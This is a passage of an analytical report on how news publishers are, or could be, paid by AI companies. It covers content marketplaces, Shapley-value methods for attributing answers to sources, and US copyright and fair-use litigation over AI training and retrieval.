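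The Justice Department had warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google argued that a breakup would endanger technology that handles 55 million requests a second. Brinkema also saw AI as a possible threat to the growth of advertising on the open web, and counted this against a breakup. Montoya disagrees with the ruling but calls the new rules a good first step if the court enforces them.

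Google has appealed, and publishers are still waiting for compensation. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a wider group of website publishers have their own case against Google in New York. They have asked the judge not to let Google use its appeal to postpone the trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

Brinkema's rules on equal treatment and on working with competitors' systems are close to what Radsch wants for content marketplaces now, before any company dominates them. Imposing such rules early would be far easier than undoing a monopoly later, but regulators could set the details too soon. Rules written in 2025 for Cloudflare's payments per fetch would have needed revision within about a year, when the company began to offer payment per use. General bans on exclusive contracts and discrimination would need revision less often than rules about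 how to count crawls.

### What publishers gain from large companies

Large companies can reply that they bring demand the startups lack, and some publishers would reasonably accept Microsoft's conflict of interest to get a buyer.

Size also reduces the cost of protecting each site. If a system for detecting disguised crawlers costs $10 million a year, a company that protects 1,000 sites must recover $10,000 from each, while one that protects a million sites needs only $10. Few local newspapers could pay the higher price. Cloudflare also sees scraping attempts across many sites, so it can recognise a crawler that a single publisher would miss. Breaking up such a service might leave small publishers with worse protection, whatever its effect on prices.

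Publishers can also sell elsewhere, since most direct deals are non-exclusive. Radsch answers that a few large competitors may still leave sellers with poor terms. Google competes with Facebook and Amazon for advertising, and Amazon competes with other retailers yet takes an effective 45 percent from the independent merchants on its site. These examples show that competition doesn't guarantee low fees, but not that publishers already face the same situation in licensing, where new marketplaces are still opening and no operator has most of the sales.

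The reply works much better for Microsoft and Cloudflare than for Google. A publisher that leaves Microsoft's or Cloudflare's marketplace loses only the payments it earned there, but no other company can replace the readers who come from Google.

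## What content is worth to an AI system, and why most publishers are paid nothing

Most negotiations over what an AI company should pay a publisher start from the visits the publisher has lost. In the Brookings essay, Radsch calls this measure "radically incomplete". It leaves out what the AI company gains, which can be very different from what the publisher loses. Suppose a chatbot's answers about the school board vote replace 100 visits to the newspaper's story. At $10 in advertising per thousand visits, the newspaper loses $1. But the chatbot couldn't have answered those 100 people without the story, and the answers may be worth more than $1 to a company that charges for subscriptions.

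### What publishers contribute

In a 2024 brief that preceded the report, Radsch divided the value of journalism to AI into three stages. Archives help build the original model. Edited, well-labelled articles help improve it through fine-tuning. Current news and archives supply products that retrieve documents to answer questions. Radsch suggested pricing each use differently. For example, a commercial training licence might cost more than on-demand access, and a search company might bid for breaking news from one region.

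According to Price, the 2026 report gives a longer list: training, fine-tuning, factual grounding, access to current information and the credibility of the answers. The school board story could contribute in all these ways. It is a sample of clear English for training, it supplies a new fact, and a link to a known local newspaper may make a reader more willing to believe the answer.

Old articles can matter for retrieval too. Miso.ai, a startup that builds answer services for publishers, found that 80 percent of its answers relied on material more than 30 days old, according to Radsch's brief. The figure may not hold for ChatGPT, but it suggests that a publisher shouldn't sell only its latest news.

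These uses can't be priced separately and added up, because some of them overlap. One retrieved story supplies both the fact and its freshness, so a publisher that charged for each would be charging twice. Usefulness also sets only an upper limit on the price, because a buyer that can get the same fact elsewhere for less will do so. The buyer's income sets another limit. Radsch's brief advises publishers to be realistic about this and cites an estimate that a ChatGPT query cost 0.36 cents to answer. Paying six sources one cent each would have added six cents, almost 17 times the cost of the answer. That estimate is old, but an AI company still can't pay its sources more per answer than the answer brings in.

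### Training and retrieval as one "value stack"

Buyers increasingly want to pay only for retrieval. Radsch objects that training and retrieval are "layers of the same value stack", because a system can use a retrieved article only after being trained on material that includes publishers' work. In the Brookings essay, Radsch calls it a "category error" to price the retrieved article while treating the trained model as something publishers have already donated.

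Radsch is right that a chatbot needs both a trained model and the newspaper's story to report last night's vote. But because removing either one ruins the answer, the owners of each could claim the answer's entire value, and the AI company can't pay that to both. Chip makers and electricity suppliers could make the same claim. Radsch's argument shows that training material deserves a share greater than zero, but not how large the share should be.

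Buyers have reason to leave training out of licences because they already have the content they need. Wendalyn Nichols, a publishing strategist, told The European that a company has no reason to renew a licence after training on the data, because the model can't unlearn it. A newspaper can still withhold new stories, but its bargaining power over past training comes mostly from the threat of a lawsuit.

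A publisher could still act on Radsch's argument by refusing to sell new stories unless the fee also covers past training. That would work for a publisher whose new stories are hard to replace, but others would probably lose the sale.

### What one newspaper adds to a training corpus

The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that licensing can't supply the data for training a leading model. He says any single work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Only large owners of content have enough to be worth negotiating with, and even they don't have nearly enough to train a model. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

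That comes to roughly 47 million tokens a year. If the Times had published at that rate since its founding in 1851, its archive would total about 8 billion tokens, or 0.06 percent of Llama 3's training data. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, told The European that this is why archives sell for less than current news. James Grimmelmann of Cornell expects AI companies to drop an individual's work from a dataset rather than negotiate over it.

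Many contributions that are each close to zero can add up to a lot. Radsch's brief reports that news and media make up 13 percent of one widely used web dataset. If Llama 3's data had the same mix, news would account for about 2 trillion tokens. Meta could then have dropped any one newspaper without noticing, but dropping all news would have removed a substantial part of its training data. Sag's figure explains well why a newspaper negotiating alone gets little for training, but it is a much weaker guide to what the news industry as a whole contributes.

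Counting tokens also treats a forum post and an investigation as equally useful per word. Sag allows for this in the ProMarket article, where he says the Times may be "the cherry on top for the training data sundae", but a few such sources are not enough to train a model. Stratton (2025) rejects the conclusion altogether, arguing in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that AI companies put speed ahead of copyright compliance and now try to avoid responsibility by calling licensing impossible.

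Even if one publisher adds little, AI companies may have had reasons besides the value of the text to pay some publishers so much. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* suggests that these include avoiding expensive lawsuits, reaching material that would otherwise be unavailable, building products that need the publisher's cooperation, and shutting out competitors. Sag describes OpenAI's deals with Axel Springer and News Corp as fees for access to paywalled articles and the right to summarise them. The sums in the big deals are therefore poor evidence of what training data is worth.

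### Why retrieval gives a single source more weight

Sag's argument about scale applies to training, but a retrieval system uses only a handful of documents for each answer, so one source can make a large difference. When Sag asked Claude why a court had let Google keep its Chrome browser, Claude drew on about a dozen news sources. Sag accepts that there is a case for licensing this kind of use, because the answers may quote or closely paraphrase the retrieved documents.

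Mark Lemley of Stanford goes further, telling The European that companies using retrieval "may need to license content from all news sources", which could force them into continuing relationships with publishers. This is presumably because a company can't predict which newspaper will publish the only report on a school closure. Its system would need that report to answer a question about the closure, even though a model can be trained without the newspaper.

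"All news sources" is probably too many in practice, because an AI company can skip an unlicensed outlet whenever a licensed one has the same story. Pachal also cites research by the marketing company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. If AI companies pay only for pages that appear in answers, publishers earn nothing from the other 85 percent.

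Pachal thinks those pages have some value too. Ahrefs, another marketing company, studied 1.4 million prompts and found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credited it. A page that is useless for one question may also be ideal for the next. An app that answers a single question has little reason to pay for such pages, but Lemley's prediction best fits a company that builds a searchable index for many apps, which benefits from having as many sources as possible.

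### Three ways to price a source

One approach is to pay what the content cost to produce. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training data for 64 language models from scratch. The estimates are deliberately low. They assume writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a 600-word story about a school board meeting would take 20 minutes to write and cost $1.28, excluding the time spent at the meeting.

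Even at these rates, the data would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. At the same rates, Llama 3's training data would have cost about $24 billion, assuming a token is three-quarters of a word. Kandpal and Raffel also compared ten AI companies' data costs with their annual revenue. The data would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue for eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue for three. AI companies have grown quickly since then, so the data would cost a smaller share of their revenue today.

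Production cost shows how much unpaid work goes into a model, but it is a poor guide to price. If content were priced by that cost, a six-month investigation that no chatbot user asks about would earn far more than a quick report that answers a million questions. The publisher has also already recovered some of the cost from readers and advertisers.

Another approach is to pay a source for its marginal contribution, which is the value of an answer with the source minus its value without it. This rewards a newspaper for being useful, but it fails badly when two sources say the same thing, because the answer is worth the same without either one and so neither is paid.

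Suppose outlets A and B both report that a school board voted to close a school, and an answer with that fact is worth $1. If the AI company removes A, the answer is still worth $1 because B reports the same fact. A's marginal contribution is therefore zero, and so is B's. If the company paid each outlet for its marginal contribution, it would owe nothing for a fact it couldn't have got without at least one of them. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses nearly the same example to argue against this method.

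Their alternative comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The sources arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the value it adds to those already there. The Shapley value is a source's average credit over every possible order of arrival:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i)]

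Here v is the value of the answer that a given set of sources makes possible. Outlets A and B can arrive in two orders. In each order, the first outlet adds $1 and the second adds nothing, so each outlet averages 50 cents.

Now suppose the $1 answer has two equally valuable parts, the vote and the reason for it. A and B both report the vote, but only outlet C found out the reason.

| Rule | A (vote) | B (vote) | C (reason) | Total |
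|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33¢ | 33¢ | 33¢ | $1 (rounded) |
| Marginal contribution | 0¢ | 0¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| Shapley value | 25¢ | 25¢ | 50¢ | $1 |

The Shapley value pays out the full dollar and gives C more for its exclusive reporting. It is the only rule that always meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, sources that contribute equally get equal shares, a source that adds nothing gets nothing, and shares from different answers can be added together.

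These conditions don't cover everything a newspaper would consider fair. The calculation doesn't account for who had the story first. If A sent a reporter to the meeting and B rewrote A's article an hour later, each still gets half. If there are nine rewrites, A gets a tenth. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that the method encourages original work because it pays little for redundant documents, but it also pays the original reporter less whenever others copy the story. They acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of creating the content.

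An owner can also profit from duplicates. If A publishes the story on three sites and B publishes it on one, the four copies earn equal shares and A's owner collects three-quarters of the money. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a similar trick for training data, in which a company splits its data among shell companies to increase its share of royalties. The paper proposes a version of the formula that resists this. A payment system for news would need a similar defence, and preferably a way to identify the first report.

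### Tracing an answer to the documents it retrieved

All of these rules require working out what each source contributed. This attribution problem is much easier for retrieved documents because the AI company has a list of them.

Exact Shapley values are expensive even then. The software has to write and grade a new answer for every combination of sources, which means 255 answers for eight documents. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, found a cheaper method:

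1. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points, such as the vote and the reason for it.
2. It scores how well each source supports each key point.
3. For each key point, the software divides the credit among the sources that support it. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and A gets the remaining 0.3. A ends up with 0.6 and B with 0.3.
4. The software adds up each source's credit across all the key points.

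Patel and colleagues tested the method on 295 questions, each with six possible sources. They compared the sources it ranked highest with those human labellers had marked as relevant, and scored the match by dividing the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one. The method scored above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, and used less than 6 percent of the computing that exact Shapley values need.

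This is a strong result for identifying which sources mattered, but measuring how much each one mattered is harder. The method's ranking of sources agreed strongly with the exact Shapley ranking on two of the three sets of questions, but only moderately on the third, which had messier documents and is probably the closest to the open web. The exact Shapley values are also imperfect, because they depend on a language model's grades. In one test, the grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing to a human reader.

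The method also gives no extra credit for confirmation. A second newspaper that independently confirms a disputed fact makes the answer more reliable, but the method only splits the first newspaper's payment between them. Patel and colleagues suggest that future work develop a version that rewards corroboration.

Simple rules take less computation, but they can give very different results. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested them on 48 questions about Amazon products, each answered from eight customer reviews. Equal shares differed from the Shapley value by more than 150 percent on average, and shares based on each review's relevance to the question differed by more than 30 percent. An error of 150 percent means, for example, that a review with a fair share of 5 percent gets 12.5 percent. These differences are errors only if one accepts the Shapley value as the fair amount, but they show how much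 payments can depend on the choice of rule.

Attribution of this quality is good enough to divide a pool of revenue, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over many thousands of answers. It is not reliable enough to settle a dispute over a single answer. Suppose an answer earns one cent, the AI company shares half of it, as ProRata does, and a newspaper's Shapley share is one half. The newspaper gets a quarter of a cent, so 400 such answers earn it $1.

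Small publishers could also be paid unevenly from month to month. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest saving money by calculating shares for a random sample of queries and applying the results to the rest. Payments would average out correctly over time, but if a newspaper's stories contribute to 100 answers a month, a one-in-100 sample has about a 37 percent chance of missing them all. The newspaper would then get nothing that month and too much in another.

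### Tracing an answer to training data

With training data, there is no short list of documents to start from. The direct test of what a newspaper's articles contribute would be to retrain the model without them and see how its answers change, but that would take a new training run for every newspaper.

Researchers use estimates instead. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes the best-known kind, influence functions, which approximate how a change to one training example would alter the model's output. During training, each document shifts the model's internal numbers in some direction. The software calculates which direction would make a particular answer more likely and gives more credit to documents whose shifts match it more closely. Other methods look for training documents that resemble the answer, either in how the model processes them internally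 or in the words they share.

These methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks. Methods of the same type agreed moderately about which documents mattered, while methods of different types agreed little, and how much depended on the task. A newspaper could therefore be near the top of the payment list under one method and far down it under another, and there is no accepted standard for deciding which list is right. The methods did better at judging which of two documents mattered more, but setting a royalty requires knowing how much each one mattered.

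Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *DATE-LM* that no method was best at every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that influence-based methods exist for smaller language models, but that researchers doubt both how well they perform and what they measure. *Scalable Data Attribution* proposes doing most of the work in advance so that calculating royalties for each query would take little computation, but this would not settle which method to trust.

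Radsch is more optimistic, and said on the call with The Capitol Forum that some startups can already trace where an answer came from. Radsch also pointed to Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. But Content ID looks for copies of a known work, and a model's answer usually doesn't copy the articles that shaped it. The institute's proposal to pay publishers whenever an AI output relies on their work is realistic for retrieved documents, but tracing an output to training data is still a research problem.

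Sag claims that current technology can't trace which works AI systems use. That claim is fair for training but too broad for retrieval. Sag uses it to argue that a collecting society for training data, modelled on the American music society ASCAP, could only divide its money equally among everyone whose writing was in the corpus. If a $1 billion fund had two billion claimants, each would be due 50 cents, and under ASCAP's $1 minimum for direct deposits, nobody would get anything.

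Payment for training therefore has to use a cruder method than paying by influence on each answer, such as a flat fee or a share based on how much text a publisher supplied. This makes Radsch's "value stack" hard to put into practice. Even if everyone agreed that training deserved half of an answer's revenue, nobody could reliably say which newspapers had earned it.

### The unpaid majority

The Open Markets Institute calls the bottom tier of the market an "uncompensated majority". That is almost certainly accurate, though nobody seems to have fully counted the publishers that AI companies pay. According to Price's summary of the report, Perplexity's publisher programme has about 20 outlets and Microsoft's marketplace launched with eight invited publishers. OpenAI's roughly 35 partners bring the total to about 63, or fewer if some appear on more than one list. The number of titles is higher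 because a single partner, such as News Corp, can own many newspapers.

The marketplaces have far more members. According to Pachal, TollBit says that more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology, but a site earns nothing from it until a crawler pays. Ulrike Langer, who analyses AI in journalism, told The European that industry-wide deals may cover thousands of outlets, but that there is little evidence of meaningful revenue for the smaller ones. Individual journalists seem to do even worse. The European cites a 2024 study by the CREATe Centre in which 93 percent of freelance journalists had never received income from platform licensing deals. That figure covers platforms in general and predates many of the AI deals.

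For most small publishers, a contract would cost more than it brought in. Exa, a reseller of web content, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. If AI services retrieved a local newspaper's stories 20,000 times a month and the newspaper received the full price, it would earn $20 a month, or $240 a year. Three hours with a lawyer at $300 an hour would cost $900. According to Radsch's brief, Perplexity's head, Aravind Srinivas, has said that AI companies don't give priority to smaller publishers.

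A marketplace with a standard contract removes most of the legal cost, but the newspaper still earns only $240. Even a Shapley share of 100 percent is worth little when few people ask the question. National newspapers can also afford to sue, which gives an AI company a reason to pay them regardless of how useful their articles are.

Some small outlets may be worth more to AI companies than their size suggests. Langer says the companies want what the open web lacks, including court records, council minutes and regional languages. Sag's argument about scale is also weaker for a language with little text online. A small newspaper would add almost nothing to an English corpus, but one published in an Indigenous language could supply a noticeable share of the text available in that language. Whether it is paid depends on how much the AI company expects to earn from the language's speakers, which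 may be very little.

Part of Radsch's complaint about the third tier is that the market doesn't pay for journalism's civic value. Better attribution wouldn't change that. When a local reporter's presence at council meetings discourages officials from misusing public money, the whole town benefits, including people who never read the newspaper. But an AI company can't sell answers about misconduct that didn't happen, so it would pay nothing for this deterrence even if it paid every source its exact Shapley value.

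## How copyright law affects the price of a licence

A content licence is partly a promise not to sue. An AI company that is sure it may use a newspaper's articles without permission will pay only for extras, such as a live feed or the pages behind a paywall. A company that thinks it might lose in court will also pay to remove that risk, but no more than it expects the risk to cost.

### What the threat of a lawsuit is worth

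American law lets a copyright owner claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits. An owner that registered the work in time can instead claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose a newspaper group has registered 20,000 articles and an AI company sees a 30 percent chance of losing to it. At the minimum rate, the expected damages are:

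20,000 × $750 × 0.30 = $4.5 million

If the company would also spend $3 million on its defence, win or lose, a lawsuit would cost it $7.5 million on average, so that is the most it should pay to avoid one. The table shows how this maximum changes with the odds and the damages. The $3,000 rate is roughly what Anthropic paid per book in a 2025 settlement with authors.

| Chance of losing | Ceiling at $750 per article | Ceiling at $3,000 per article |
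|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3 million | $3 million |
| 10% | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| 30% | $7.5 million | $21 million |
| 50% | $10.5 million | $33 million |

The newspaper group has a minimum price too. If suing also costs it $3 million, it can expect to net $1.5 million at the lower rate with a 30 percent chance of winning, so it should accept any offer above that. A local newspaper with 2,000 registered articles could expect only $450,000 in damages, far less than the case would cost, so the AI company can probably ignore its threats to sue. A publisher that never registered its articles is in an even weaker position. If its actual loss is a licence fee of one cent per article, its claim for 20,000 articles is worth $200.

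The ceiling on the price may be higher than the table suggests, because a judge can also order a company to stop using the material, and removing articles from a trained model is very difficult. But the company's odds of losing in court matter a great deal, and they depend mostly on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

### The four factors

A judge weighs four factors together, and no single one has to decide the case:

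- **Purpose of the use.** Courts favour "transformative" uses, which do something new with a work instead of taking over its original role. AI companies argue that training extracts patterns of language from an article and gives nobody the article to read. Retrieval is harder to defend. A parent who asks a chatbot about the school board vote wants the same thing from the story as the newspaper's own readers.
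- **Nature of the work.** Factual writing gets less protection than fiction, which helps AI companies against newspapers.
- **Amount copied.** Training copies whole articles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, argues that what matters is how much of the text reaches the public.
- **Effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** This factor takes up much of the argument in AI cases.

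Radsch told The Capitol Forum that AI companies' use of content fails the fair use test on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work and the effect on the market. The claim about the nature of the work is the weakest for news. Radsch argues that many facts are unknown until a journalist goes to a war zone, at great expense, to find them. This is a good reason to pay reporters, but the Supreme Court decided in 1991 that the work of finding a fact doesn't make it copyrightable. Anyone may therefore report how a school board voted, although a newspaper owns its own account of the meeting.

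Publishers allege three kinds of market harm: AI answers can replace their articles, AI systems can flood the market with competing writing, and publishers can lose the fees they would have charged for the use. Lost clicks don't automatically count as market harm. In the Google Books case, the federal appeals court in New York reasoned that copyright doesn't protect an author from losing a sale because a reader needed only a fact from the book.

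### Two rulings on books

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on authors' books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". He did not extend that finding to the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library, and he let that part of the case go towards trial.

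Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, covering roughly half a million books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) links the settlement to the downloading of pirate libraries. Statutory damages for that many books could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion, so even a small chance of the worst outcome made $1.5 billion look cheap. The authors had also sued as a class, which spreads the cost of one lawsuit over many owners who could not afford to sue alone.

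Anthropic's settlement of $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of a licence. It settled claims over past copying and gave Anthropic no permission to train on books in future. AI companies also get most news articles through crawlers rather than pirate libraries. A settlement doesn't bind other courts, and how much a pirated source matters is still disputed. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate committee that Alsup's remarks on pirated books were dicta, or comments not needed to decide the case. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues in a brief in another case that fair use should not depend on where the data came from.

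In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but more reluctantly. The authors lost because they offered too little evidence of market harm. Chhabria wrote that developers will "generally need to pay copyright holders" because their models can produce so many competing works. The decision covered only the authors who had sued, so others can still sue with better evidence.

Poor evidence of harm has also weakened a copyright holder's case outside generative AI. In April 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found that the website UpCodes was probably allowed to republish technical standards that had become part of building codes. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the result depended on the standards body's failure to prove harm to its market.

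### The first appeals ruling

The same court, the Third Circuit, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence had trained a competing search engine on material based on thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross's product used AI to find relevant opinions and didn't write new text.

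Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in 2025, reasoning that a tool built to compete with Westlaw was not transformative. The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were copyrightable and that Ross's use was not fair. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls this the first such ruling by an American appeals court.

The reach of the *Thomson Reuters* ruling is uncertain. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports, and stressed that it did not involve generative AI. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) nevertheless sees the ruling as a warning for companies like OpenAI. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

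Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence is a fair example of the problem.

The result is somewhat encouraging for publishers. AI companies often argue that training does no harm if the product doesn't reproduce the works, yet Ross lost even though its product returned court opinions rather than headnotes. But Ross was building a direct competitor to the database it copied from. Chatbots that answer news questions compete with newspapers in a similar way, unlike models that mostly write software.

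### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

Radsch told The Capitol Forum that the existence of a licensing market with thousands of publishers helps the publishers' case on the fourth factor of fair use, market harm. If TollBit offers an article for one cent and an AI company takes it without paying, the publisher has lost a cent.

The objection is that this argument is circular. The AI company owes the cent only if it needs permission, and the court must decide whether it does. Every fair use, such as a critic quoting a novel, deprives an owner of a fee it might have charged. If that loss were enough to rule out fair use, nothing would qualify. ProMarket describes the same paradox, noting that the practicality of licensing may influence whether companies need licences at all.

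Judges have disagreed about whether lost training fees count as harm. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them. Bibas did count them in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, writing that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025). Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) told the Third Circuit in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* that counting such fees is not circular reasoning.

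The New York appeals court, whose precedents govern the Times' case, has limited which lost licence fees copyright owners can claim. In 1994 it ruled against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought permission through an existing licensing service. The court counted only lost fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. In 2006, in a case about concert posters reproduced in a book on the Grateful Dead, it ruled that owners can't claim lost fees for a transformative use.

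Under those two decisions, a judge would have to assess how transformative the AI use is before counting the fees. Radsch's argument is therefore much stronger for retrieval than for training, because the purpose of retrieval is closer to a newspaper's own.

The evidence of a market is also weaker than the number of participating publishers suggests. A publisher that has joined TollBit but sold nothing shows only that a seller exists. Radsch and Montoya themselves complain that most publishers earn nothing, which AI companies could cite to argue that no working market exists. Large direct deals are better evidence, but only if they cover training. The Justice Department describes some of them as payments for access to paywalled or real-time material, which AI companies might need to buy even if training is fair use.

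### The argument over market dilution

Chhabria's idea that AI output can harm authors without copying their work is called market dilution. Suppose a model trained on romance novels lets people produce thousands of new ones. None of them copies a particular book, but together they may take most of its sales. The U.S. Copyright Office supported a similar theory in May 2025.

The U.S. Department of Justice objects that Chhabria treated two separate uses, training a model and answering users, as one. It says that training copies whole books without showing them to anyone, and that the answers the public sees usually contain nothing protected. It adds that Chhabria acknowledged that dilution had never made a difference in an earlier case. It argues that by his logic, Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, should have been liable to Hemingway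 for everything she published later.

*Market Dilution or Market Delusion?* (2026), published on December 3 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that the dilution theory would give authors control over whole genres and treat new works like pirated copies. It also calls the theory anticompetitive. Lee disagreed with Chhabria on dilution too, and advised Congress to wait for the higher courts.

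The critics are right that copyright has never protected a genre. But the Didion example leaves out scale, the main reason for Chhabria's concern. A writer who learns from Hemingway publishes a few books, while a model can produce thousands in a day. The fair-use law also requires courts to consider the effect on a work's market or value, and doesn't expressly limit that to harm from copies.

The dilution argument may help newspapers less than it helps novelists. A model can write another romance without new information, but it can't report last night's vote until it gets the result from someone. Newspapers have a stronger complaint that AI answers replace their articles, and that complaint needs no new legal theory if the answers copy enough of the wording.

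### The newspapers' cases against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is handling the case together with lawsuits from other newspapers, authors and Ziff Davis, which owns websites such as CNET and PCMag. In September 2026 Microsoft asked for a judgment that its training is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The news organisations opposed the companies' motions in October, arguing that the companies want freedom to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

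Stein had not ruled by November 2. On that date, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of works at issue at 10.8 million. At $750 each, damages would be $8.1 billion. The total depends heavily on what counts as a work. If a court treated each newspaper issue as one work and each issue contained 100 articles, damages at the same rate would be $81 million.

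OpenAI published a post with excerpts from 20 briefs that support it, by librarians, law professors, an investor and others. Rijo notes that the post didn't mention any briefs for the newspapers. It also left out a filing in support of neither side by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

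That distinction may matter more to future prices than the ruling on training, because buyers increasingly want retrieval. The U.S. Department of Justice limits its argument to training and accepts that some outputs may raise different questions. In November 2025, another New York judge let publishers pursue claims that the AI company Cohere's summaries replace their articles, but ruled only that the complaint was sufficient to proceed. No American appeals court has settled whether a chatbot may retrieve an article and summarise it without permission.

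Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI broke the law against bypassing digital locks when its crawlers ignored robots.txt. Judge Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025 because robots.txt is only a request to stay out and doesn't control access. The main copyright claims survived, but any publisher using robots.txt will need a barrier that does control access if it wants the protection of the digital locks law.

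It can also be reasonable for both sides to wait for the courts to rule. A publisher that expects the Times to win might refuse a cheap licence now, while an AI company that expects to win might offer very little. They are more likely to agree if both are unsure and neither can afford the worst outcome.

### Whether every answer is a new infringement

A copyright owner has three years to sue, and AI companies trained some of their models longer ago than that. Radsch suggested to The Capitol Forum that each answer an AI system gives might be another violation, because the system draws on its training every time. On this theory, a publisher that has long known that an AI company copied its work in 2021 could still sue in December 2026 over every answer since December 2023.

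The Supreme Court held in 2014 that each new infringing act starts its own three-year period for bringing a claim. But it is difficult to show that a model commits such an act when it answers a question. Copyright covers acts such as copying a work, distributing it and displaying it in public, and a model ordinarily answers without reopening the articles it was trained on.

The theory works better if the model itself contains a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that it does when it has memorised a work. A German court agreed in November 2025 in a case that GEMA, a music collecting society, brought against OpenAI. It held that both the song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models and the lyrics ChatGPT produced for users were unlawful copies. Neither the paper nor the court treated every answer as an infringement of everything in the training data.

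European law has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, instead of an open-ended fair-use test. One version of the exception is for research organisations. Another lets companies mine material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved its rights, so Radsch is only partly right that the exception excludes commercial use. The German court found that the exception didn't cover memorised lyrics.

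Authors suing OpenAI make a similar claim to Radsch's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025) reports that they treat outputs as a "separate, independent basis" for infringement. But their claim is about what the outputs contain, while Radsch argues that using the model is always unlawful. None of the rulings in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross* adopts her theory, and *Bartz* points against it, since Judge Alsup wrote that it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they later draw on a book to write something new.

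Publishers may rarely need the theory. An AI company commits a new act when it copies their articles to train a new model, or when its retrieval system fetches them again. Stein also refused in April 2025 to dismiss claims over older copying, because the time limit can run from when the owner should have discovered it. Even if Radsch is right, statutory damages are awarded per work, not per infringement, so a publisher would still receive only one award for an article that contributes to a million answers.

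### Whether requiring licences would harm competition

The Justice Department's September filing seems to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Besides its legal arguments, the department argues on economic grounds that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to pay for them, leaving a few firms in control of AI. It also argues that the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies, because they have published the most, and that developers in countries that don't respect American copyright would gain an advantage.

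Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, replied two weeks later in *Ziff Davis CEO* (Shah, 2026), pointing out that AI companies have already signed dozens of deals and that the department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. OpenAI has told investors that it expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030. American music royalties come to less than $20 billion a year, and Shah calls a similar amount for news a "rounding error" in AI companies' total expenses.

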